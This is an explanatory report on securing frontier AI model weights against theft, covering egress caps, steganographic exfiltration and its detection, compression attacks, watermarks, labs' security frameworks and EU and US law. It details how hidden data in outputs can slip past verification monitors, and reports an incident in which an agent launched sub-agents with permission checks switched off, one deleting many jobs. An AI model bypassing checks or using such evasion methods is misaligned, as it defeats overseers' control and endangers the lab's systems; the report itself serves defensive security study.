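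Banks already keep encryption keys in sealed devices that can erase their contents when someone tries to open them. But a key is tiny, and the device does little calculation with it. A similar device for model weights would have to hold up to several terabytes, or split them among many units, and either run the model itself or send the weights to nearby chips without exposing them. It would also have to release a lot of heat. Repairs would be awkward because opening a unit would erase its weights, though the lab could load a new copy.

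## Can the copying of weights be slowed down or noticed?

A lab can slow the copying of weights over a network from days to months, which gives it time to notice the theft. This matters most when a thief already controls the machines that run the model. It doesn't help against someone who carries a storage device out of the building.

Most stolen data, such as emails or source code, is small enough for an intruder to send out in minutes without adding much to a company's normal traffic. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, while its answers are short pieces of text. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed using this difference to protect the weights. The lab caps how much data can leave its servers (an egress limit), so that even a thief in full control of them can't get the weights out quickly. This works only if the lab's normal outgoing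 traffic isn't vastly larger than the weights. A commenter on the proposal thought this condition was reasonably likely to hold for a lab's most capable model.

### How long a copy takes

The basic calculation is

time to copy = compressed size of the weights ÷ covert data rate.

The covert data rate is the amount of stolen data that the thief can send out each day without setting off an alarm.

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, and partners receive 100 billion tokens (word fragments) a day at 4 bytes each, or 400 gigabytes. If the lab caps outgoing data at that level and checks nothing else, a thief who uses the whole allowance can copy the weights in 2.5 days. The partners would get no answers and would complain, so a careful thief would hide stolen data inside real answers. If checks on the answers limit hidden data to 1% of the traffic, the thief gets 4 gigabytes a day and needs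 250 days.

The delay gives the lab more chances to notice the theft. If the lab has a chance p of detecting it each day, the thief finishes unnoticed after T days with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p were 1%, a number chosen only for illustration, that probability would be about 98% for the 2.5-day theft and 8% for the 250-day one. A slow thief also ends up with an older model. Anthropic, for example, went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months.

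### Why a withheld model can have a tighter cap

A model with few users sends out little data, so the lab can set a much lower cap without inconveniencing anyone. If partners received only 1 billion tokens a day, the daily cap could be 4 gigabytes, and copying all the weights would take 250 days even if nobody checked the answers. With the 1% check, it would take about 68 years.

Mythos Preview could have had a cap like this, but Mythos 5 and its successors can't, at least on the machines that also serve Fable to the public.

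The kind of output also affects how low a lab can set its cap on outgoing data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an average user receives 240,000 bits of text a day. Someone who also receives an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video gets about 9.2 billion bits, or 38,500 times as much. A lab can keep the cap low by producing media on other machines, so that the machines holding the language model send out only text.

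It could also compress the text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more concisely, then encoded them using a language model's predictions, since predictable words need fewer bits. This shrank the answers to 3.4–3.9% of their original size. At that rate, the 400 gigabytes in the example would become about 15, and copying the weights would take more than two months with no other checks. A machine outside the cap would have to unpack the text, and a partner who needs an exact patch may not want a rewritten one.

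The same study tried a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the cap asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and revises its own answer, so only ten bits have to leave the protected machines. Of the problems that Claude Opus had solved and the smaller Claude Haiku had failed, Haiku solved 23–72% on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones when Opus answered its questions. But much of this gain came from Haiku's extra thinking. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Haiku solved 11% of these problems when it answered its own questions and 7% when Opus answered them. The method doesn't look ready to replace full answers for security work.

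### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who controls the server can hide data in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. For instance, the server could write "large" to send a 0 and "big" to send a 1, and an accomplice with a normal account could read the message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to limit this.

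Their method relies on how the software picks each token from the model's scores. The choice is partly random, and a starting number called a seed determines the random part. With the same weights, prompt and seed, another computer should therefore pick almost exactly the same tokens:

1. A gateway between the server and its users logs every request, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these at random, so that the thief can't predict which.
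3. It runs the model over each request and answer and works out which token the seed should have produced at every position.
4. It compares these with the tokens in the answer and estimates whether rounding errors could explain any mismatch.
5. The security team investigates mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain.

The third step costs less than writing the answer did, because the model can process a finished text all at once. The lab also doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

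Rounding errors are what make this difficult. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so the scores vary slightly, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the other one may win. The checker has to accept both, which leaves the thief a choice. If it would accept aₜ different tokens at position t, an answer can hide at most

log₂ a₁ + log₂ a₂ + …

bits. A position with one acceptable token contributes nothing, and a position with two contributes one bit. In the experiments, about 2% of positions were open to more than one token. If each had two, an answer of 1,000 tokens could hide 20 bits. A thief with a free choice from the whole vocabulary could hide about 16,000.

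Rinberg and Karvonen's team tested the method on four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, it limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, making a theft at least 200 times slower. At 0.5%, the theft in the example above would take 500 days. That percentage is an upper bound, so a real thief would probably take longer.

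The paper gives two different false-alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. If the lab checked all 100 billion tokens in the example, even the lower rate would produce 10 million false alarms a day, and a 1% rate would produce 1 billion.

The method also covers only one route. Rinberg and colleagues assume the thief can't signal through the timing of replies, use a developer's laptop, steal a backup or take the hardware. They also assume the logs are complete and nobody has tampered with the checking server. If a host runs both the model and the checks, the method protects the lab from a hacker inside the host's systems but not from the host itself.

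### Telling a slow leak from noise

A thief who copies the weights slowly may leave too little evidence in any one answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore combines evidence across answers. Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

Their test looks for mismatches at positions where the right token was a clear winner, since rounding errors rarely cause those. It keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each answer it multiplies the score by

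1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, and q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain one. The test sets λ, the size of the adjustment, from earlier answers. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, for example, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it.

The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. If the server is honest, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Another 0.5% allows for a bad estimate of q, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. The full test averages seven scores that use different definitions of a clear winner. Its guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to estimate q, so a lab would have to recalibrate the test when any of them changed.

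In the experiments, the test caught every thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also turned the 2025 detector into an alarm that goes off at the first token it labels dangerous. It went off on at least 98% of harmless runs of 250 answers and missed every thief who didn't know the seed. The 2025 paper left each lab to decide how to combine the evidence, so this result shows that relying on the first flagged token is a bad way to do it, not that the checks are useless.

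A thief who knows the seed can limit the hidden data to places where tokens are nearly tied, and is much harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the new test caught such a thief in every run at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, it almost never caught the thief within 250 answers. The highest rate it missed completely was about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, copying the terabyte in the example would take more than seven years.

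At the same rate, however, a secret as small as a 256-bit decryption key would fit into fewer than 9,000 tokens. A thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights would need only that key to decrypt it.

These attacks need an accomplice who can see the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which Anthropic's API doesn't return. A thief could still use a slower code that needs only the text.

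### What compression does for the thief

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model has to work immediately and run fast. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with more training. Brown and colleagues tested how much more a thief could compress a model this way. Their method divides the weights into small groups, replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short list of patterns, and later retrains the model.

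They report compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", but the evidence is good only for the lower end of that range. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, or about 14 times, slightly below that range. After retraining, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 54.9%, down from 56.5%. A model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight, though it got only a twentieth as much retraining. The paper suggests that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160 times, but this estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and nobody tested whether the compressed model still worked.

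The table applies 16-fold compression to the running example.

| Outgoing traffic and checks | 1 terabyte | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens a day, no checks | 2.5 days | Under 4 hours |
| 100 billion tokens a day, hidden data held to 1% | 250 days | 16 days |
| 1 billion tokens a day, no checks | 250 days | 16 days |
| 1 billion tokens a day, hidden data held to 1% | 68 years | 4 years |

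The right-hand column may be too pessimistic. Companies often run models at 8 or 4 bits per weight, and compressing a 4-bit file to 1 bit per weight would shrink it only about fourfold.

Brown and colleagues also consider the theft of a model with 1.8 trillion weights, in which the thief uses 200,000 fake accounts, hides data in a tenth of the output and faces a 0.1% chance of detection each day. If the service sends only text, their figures imply that stealing the full weights would take about 16 years, or six months after 32-fold compression. Compression also raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from 0.2% to 83%. The paper's headline claim that compression cuts the time from months to days applies to a service that also sends images. If a withheld model had only 200 partners, 200,000 fake accounts would be impossible to hide, which is another advantage of having few users.

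### Three ways to change the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights themselves.

The first method trains the model so that its weights have fewer patterns for compression to exploit. This made a 1.5-billion-weight model only 3–10% harder to compress, which would add a day or two to the 16-day theft in the example.

The second defence keeps changing the weights. Parts of a model depend only on the product of two grids of numbers, so a lab can multiply one grid by a matrix and the other by its inverse without changing the model's answers. If the lab does this every few minutes, pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. But a thief can convert the pieces to a standard form that doesn't depend on the lab's matrix. The researchers repaired a single layer this way with little computing, though relearning a whole model at once was much harder. They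 concluded that the defence isn't enough by itself.

The third, a forensic watermark, looks the most useful. It makes tiny changes to chosen weights to encode a 128-bit label, which can record, for example, when and where the lab made that copy. Adding the label to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read all of it after further training. They didn't test the watermark against someone trying to remove it, and they don't seem to have checked whether it survives their own compression method.

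Anthropic could, with little effort, give AWS and Google differently watermarked copies of Mythos. If one leaked, Anthropic would know which company to investigate first. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, though, and it helps only if the lab can examine the stolen copy, as Mistral could with Miqu.

### What Anthropic has deployed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, and calls them more experimental than its other measures. An early benefit was that Anthropic had to find out where its data was going. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed. It also wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

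In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. The change was part of a security effort that began in April, for which Anthropic temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers. It also expanded its monitoring of individual machines to see unexpected behaviour as it happens.

Blocking by default controls where data can go, but a server that sends answers to customers must have at least one open route, so Anthropic also needs a cap on how much data can leave. It hasn't published the size of its caps, so outsiders can't put real numbers into the formula. It also doesn't appear to have said whether it checks answers for hidden data. The 2025 paper thanks one person for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings", but doesn't say where.

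### Every host, and every door

A thief will choose the host with the loosest limit on outgoing data. If Anthropic's own clusters let out 4 gigabytes a day but another host's machines had an unrestricted 10-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy a terabyte from that host in about 13 minutes, and the limits on Anthropic's clusters would make no difference. This is how Habryka's argument about the hosts applies in practice.

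Anthropic's published list of controls for hosts doesn't mention egress limits. The list isn't exhaustive, so AWS and Google may have them, but on Bedrock Anthropic would have to rely on AWS to set the limits and report unusual transfers. Hosts also have to let the full weights through when they move a new model between regions, and a thief could try to disguise a copy as one of these transfers. Requiring two people to approve each one would help.

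Network limits also don't stop people from carrying weights out of the building. As Karvonen (2024) points out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, weights can leave a data centre over its internet connection or physically, for example on a hard drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. Encrypting the lab's drives doesn't stop someone who can copy the decrypted weights onto their own drive. Labs and hosts therefore also have to control which devices people can connect, track every drive and search people as they leave.

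## What security have the labs promised, and what have they shown?

No leading AI lab appears to have claimed publicly that it could stop a determined state from stealing its weights, and Anthropic says that it can't. Anthropic has published more about its security than its rivals, including ten named controls, dated goals and some embarrassing failures. Outsiders have checked only parts of it, so most of what the public knows about any lab's security comes from the lab itself.

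The labs' main promises are in their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These began as voluntary documents, but some laws now require large developers to publish one. The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025).

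| Lab | Attackers covered | Protection for the weights | Hosts and other third parties | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers and basic insiders, but not states that target it or sophisticated insiders | Ten named controls, including egress limits and approval by two people | Must have equivalent controls | Certifications and hired testers; outside review of its risk reports only in some cases |
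| OpenAI | Not divided by type | Layered defences, minimal access, monitoring | No separate standard for hosts | Regular third-party audits |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on the RAND level | RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | No separate standard for hosts | None specified for security |
| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers | Few details | No separate standard for hosts | None specified for security |
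| Meta | Not divided by type | Access limited to a small team, protection against hacking | No separate standard for hosts | None specified for security |
| DeepSeek | No comparable framework | – | – | – |

### What the other labs promise

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical, and a model rated High must have security controls that meet a High standard. The 2025 framework describes this standard in broad terms, such as separating networks, isolating workloads, encrypting data and giving each employee as little access as possible. Few of these practices are specific to AI. OpenAI promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had worked out safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard, which the framework didn't describe. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and released it to approved customers, so by now it should either have a Critical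 standard or have changed the rule.

Using RAND's levels, Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. A model like Mythos, judged only on its hacking ability, would need SL2. That level is meant to stop only a lone professional hacker, so it looks far too low for a model that intelligence agencies would want.

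xAI wrote that its security was good enough to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. This is a strong claim, because such attackers include criminal gangs and corporate spies, and xAI published little evidence for it. In the same month, it sued the former engineer whom it accused of copying trade secrets about Grok.

Meta promised to restrict a high-risk model to a core research team. It also promised to stop developing a model with critical risks and to protect it from theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. That qualification lets Meta decide how much protection is worth paying for.

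DeepSeek doesn't appear to have published a comparable framework. In December 2024, it and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments, which cover infrastructure security only in general terms. DeepSeek usually releases its weights, so it has less to protect, but it would need much more than these commitments if it ever withheld a model.

### Anthropic's promise of May 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before it had determined that the model needed them. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They address six methods attackers could use to steal the weights: hacking employees' devices, going through suppliers, breaking into offices, attacking cloud systems, turning limited access into greater access, and copying the data out. One control lets only pre-approved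 software run on employees' devices, which stops much ordinary malware.

Anthropic had expected to need 5–10% of its employees for security. It reported 5.2%, a figure that included "security-adjacent roles".

The standard covered states only when they used broad, untargeted attacks. Anthropic left out state programmes that specifically target it, because it expected tests to show that the model would not make those states meaningfully more dangerous. That was a reasonable argument for Opus 4, but it is hard to apply to Mythos, whose hacking skills an intelligence agency would want. By February 2026 Anthropic said it was leaving out both these states and sophisticated insiders because its security wasn't yet good enough.

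### The February 2026 rewrite and version 3.4

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. If it couldn't, it would not train or deploy them. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, 3.4, lists the two side by side. The table shows the parts about theft.

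| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that theft won't help individuals or small teams cause a catastrophe, with precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
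| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research projects on extreme security, and central logs of critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls on the most privileged insiders |

In the two lower rows, Anthropic recommends security against well-resourced attackers but doesn't commit to providing it on its own. For AI that can automate research, it would base the requirements on the strongest plausible attacker that isn't part of a credible safety regime. Companies inside the regime wouldn't have to defend their weights against one another. If Amazon and Google belonged to it, the dispute over whether Anthropic must protect Claude from its hosts would matter less.

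Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but hacking isn't in the table because the policy has no threshold for it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blog's commentary, calls hacking the biggest driver of change in the company's latest risk assessment, even though the assessment has no chapter on it. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to count, but finds the omission odd. Mythos's weights get ASL-3 protection because of what the model knows about biology and chemistry. Under the policy, a future model that was much better at hacking but no more dangerous in the listed areas would not require stronger security.

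### The hardening that began in April 2026

Anthropic's security team concluded in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers, AI agents were working throughout the company, and the company kept adding new computing infrastructure. Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

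Anthropic says it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and retired old configurations and shared services. It says it also made internal services verify one another's identity before communicating, which makes it harder for an intruder on one machine to reach another.

The effort is good evidence that Anthropic takes theft seriously, because Anthropic gave up product work for it in a very competitive year. It is weaker evidence that the effort succeeded, since Anthropic hasn't published how many accounts had standing access before and after. Progress also seems slow. In October 2024 Anthropic was already planning to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary permissions, but eighteen months later too many accounts still had standing access.

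Anthropic's Risk Reports don't show whether its controls have become stricter or cover more machines, either. The August report just names the same ten kinds of control that Anthropic had listed in February. Some of them are useful against the attacks that partners face. For instance, Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a thief can't use a stolen login from a rented server.

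One incident in the August report suggests that logging and monitoring still had gaps. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted many jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. The agents aren't known to have touched any weights, but someone trying to steal weights would look for the same combination of sensitive access and missing logs.

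Anthropic expects the job to get harder. According to the security blog, it gave three reasons in August:

- New computing capacity comes from several providers, and some have less mature security than others.
- AI models are improving faster than defences, so attackers are too.
- Every improvement in customer checks and in defences against distillation makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

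### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continue.

Anthropic's policy lets it pause for any reason, and the company doesn't appear to have cited a rule that required this delay. Delaying training is a sensible way to improve security because weights that don't exist yet can't be stolen, whereas a lab that trains first has to protect the new model with its old defences. But changes to buildings and chips take much longer than six weeks, so the gain from this delay will probably come from finishing software changes already under way. Anthropic hasn't published a list of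 what must be in place before training starts, and without one outsiders can't judge in January whether the delay achieved its purpose.

### Goals for 2027

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals that it reports progress on but doesn't treat as binding commitments. The largest security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements across the company by 1 July 2027. The public version leaves out the details. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to this goal, because it is building its own. Claude's security would then depend less on other companies' guards and technicians, though AWS and Google would presumably still hold copies of its weights.

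Another goal was to find out what work would be like under extreme security, including on networks with no outside connection. Anthropic moved the first deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the general hardening instead. By May it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. In October it reported having "broadly achieved" the goal. It had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity, but it had put little effort into the corresponding physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

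One Anthropic project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic has a prototype running on its live service, and it now cryptographically signs all its internal token traffic. The signatures have already caught one harmless fault. Anthropic says the purpose is to ensure that nobody has tampered with the outputs. A similar check could limit how much data a thief hides in a model's answers, as Rinberg and colleagues proposed, but Anthropic's public account doesn't mention that use.

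Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for that stage, but its own general hardening isn't due until July and isn't among the goals it expects to have mostly finished by then. If Anthropic's forecast is right, the model that states would most like to steal could arrive several months before its defences are ready.

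### Which RAND level do the labs meet?

None of the five labs claims in its framework to have reached a particular RAND level. Google DeepMind recommends levels there without saying which one it meets, and Anthropic mentions SL4 only as a recommendation. OpenAI, xAI and Meta don't use the scale. xAI's claim to withstand motivated non-state attackers comes closest to SL3, but SL3 security should also stop insiders, whom xAI doesn't discuss in its short statement.

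*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the main outside estimate, which puts the leading labs at roughly SL3. This is a general judgement about several companies and isn't based on testing any of them. It may be slightly too high for Anthropic, since ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders. The estimate and Anthropic's own account agree about state attackers. According to the security blog, Anthropic wrote in August that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet stop those who chain together unknown flaws.

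### What have outsiders checked?

Anthropic has several security certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. Outside auditors grant these after examining how a company manages security and whether it follows its own controls. The certifications are useful to a customer worried about careless handling of data, but they aren't designed to show whether a capable gang could copy a model. Anthropic also hired outsiders to review its first design for ASL-3, and they suggested important improvements. It regularly pays testers to attack its systems. The review and the attacks come closer to testing whether a model could be stolen, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the results.

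METR has had deeper access on other subjects. Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in some places. METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. These reviews show that an outsider can read sensitive material and criticize it in public, and that a lab may revise its text in response.

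In February and March a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, which thezvi found worrying rather than reassuring. There seems to have been no comparable public test of whether someone could take the weights.

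Anthropic's policy doesn't require such a test. It requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information a reader would need to assess the risk. Anthropic judges that its models haven't reached that point. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can also request a review, but it didn't do so for the August report. thezvi thinks the trust should request one next time, which seems right, because Mythos was dangerous enough to withhold long before it could replace Anthropic's researchers. The policy also provides for an outside check about once a year, but this covers only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

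### Did Anthropic loosen promises that became hard to keep?

Critics can point to three changes to Anthropic's commitments in a year. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models that needed the level below. In May it narrowed its promise on insiders, just before ASL-3 first applied. In February 2026 it stopped promising to meet the higher levels regardless of what its competitors did. thezvi now expects any leading lab to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. That would defeat the purpose of promising in advance, since a company in a hurry to release a model will easily persuade itself that a rule no longer makes sense. thezvi accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but thinks labs should need much stronger reasons than they have so far.

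When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it answered this kind of criticism by citing RAND's finding that SL5 is probably beyond any company acting alone. Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining the higher levels so they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine their purpose. It also argued that if careful companies stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI advances.

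The point about SL5 is correct, and a promise to meet it would protect nothing because nobody could keep it. But RAND's finding is about SL5, and Anthropic also declines to promise SL4, the level it recommends. It would have been better for Anthropic to say what SL4 would cost and which parts one company could manage alone.

The argument about competitors applies when a spy would accept any of several equally capable models. The spy will then go to the least secure lab, so better security at one lab mostly moves the theft elsewhere. Google DeepMind made this argument a year before Anthropic's rewrite, writing that some measures lose much of their value unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what other labs do.

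If one lab is clearly ahead, though, the spy has only one target, and every improvement in that lab's security helps. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has a model that can automate research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until it can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. The promise did not cover Mythos Preview in April because Anthropic hadn't automated its research, even though it was far enough ahead in hacking capability to restrict the model.

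It is less clear how much the theft of Mythos would matter now. The security blog's author considers the freely available model GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, a thief would gain little from Mythos 5's weights. But the blog gives no test results to support the comparison, and the argument would not apply to Mythos 5.2 or the unreleased Model 2.

### How much can a lab safely publish?

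Anthropic has a good reason to keep some details secret. A thief who knew its egress limit could copy the weights slowly enough to stay below it, and one who knew which accounts were exempt from two-person approval would target those. The company also withheld some weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents, because a future model could learn of them through search indexes or training data and use them to avoid being watched.

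However, Anthropic has become more secretive. In February it marked one redaction in its list of ten controls. In August it removed caveats about six of the ten, and the security blog noted that readers can't tell which six. A missing caveat could be minor, such as a few old machines that don't yet require approval by two people, or serious, such as hundreds of people being able to bypass that approval. Anthropic also used to share its complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but under version 3.4 it only has to share them with 200 employees. It argues that a growing company needs to divide up its most sensitive information. That is sensible protection against spies, but it leaves fewer people who could notice if the public version is misleading.

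Giving the full details to a few trusted outsiders avoids most of this conflict. Anthropic has committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company with deeper access than outside testers usually get, and plans to publish, by 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments could support such arrangements. It would help if these evaluators included security specialists and could examine the hosts as well.

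The public could also learn a lot from some results that would be of little use to a thief. For example, a lab could hire a team, give it the budget and time a criminal gang would have, and ask it to try to copy a dummy file the size of the model's weights. If the team succeeded, the lab could fix the weakness before publishing the result.

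## What does the law require?

The law makes the labs' security promises partly enforceable, but mostly lets the labs decide what to promise. The European Union requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models, and California requires large developers to publish and follow their practices for securing weights. Neither rule directly requires a host to protect another company's weights. The US government's strongest tool is export control, which it used in June 2026 to restrict who could use Mythos and Fable, apparently without asking Anthropic to change how it guarded the weights.

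| Rule | Whom it binds | Unreleased models | What it demands for weights | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | Unclear if the model never reaches the market | Adequate cybersecurity | European Commission; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Yes, from development onwards | Specific measures against outsiders, insiders and the model itself | Voluntary, but the Commission uses it to judge compliance |
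| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Yes | Published security practices, which the developer must follow | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers | Yes | Much the same as California | State financial regulator |
| US export control | Anyone who transfers a controlled item | Yes, if controlled | A licence for some transfers, but no security standard | Commerce Department; prosecution for wilful violations |

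### The EU's duty of adequate cybersecurity

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that leading models passed several years ago.

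The Act doesn't define "adequate". *Recital 115*, a part of its preamble on the European Commission's site, says the protection should last for the model's entire lifecycle. It mentions theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing the weights, servers and data with digital and physical controls.

Withholding a model from the public doesn't exempt it from the Act. A company puts a model on the market by supplying it commercially, even free of charge, so giving European partners access to Mythos should count. It is less clear whether the Act covers Anthropic's internal Model 2, because the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

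### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* turns the vague duty into a list of measures. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Code is voluntary, so a company can try to show in some other way that it complies with the Act (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

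Each signatory first sets a security goal, which names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. The signatory then takes measures to meet the goal, or alternatives that work as well. For weights that nobody has published, the measures include:

- keeping track of every stored copy and preventing copying to unmanaged devices
- encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and protecting them in use, for example with confidential computing
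- limiting which people and programs can reach the weights, and restricting how much data the interfaces send out
- checking the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could get access to them
- isolating models so that they can't copy out their own weights or sabotage the company
- hiring outsiders to review and attack the defences.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the Code also covers physical security. The Code's requirements are much closer to RAND's recommendations than anything in American law is. Anthropic's policy may fall short of them because it excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. The Code doesn't specify how capable an insider a company must stop, so Anthropic can argue that it complies by defending against less capable ones. A regulator could reasonably disagree, since the people with access to the weights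 are the insiders who matter most.

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning about it. They can stop applying the security measures to a model once someone has published the weights of a more capable one. Open models are improving quickly, so the Code's security requirements may not apply to Mythos 5 for long, even if they still cover its successors.

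The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models and has been able to seek fines since August 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have enough technical staff to oversee AI agents. Such a shortage would also make it hard to check a lab's defences. No fine for poor protection of weights appears to have been made public.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". "Unreleased" most naturally describes weights that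 nobody outside the company can download. On that reading, the rule covers Mythos and even Fable, whose weights Anthropic has never published, as well as Model 2.

The law sets no minimum security standard, so a developer could describe weak security honestly and still comply. But a developer faces a civil penalty if it breaks its own published framework or makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risks. Employees and the attorney general can therefore hold the company to what it has said. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more.

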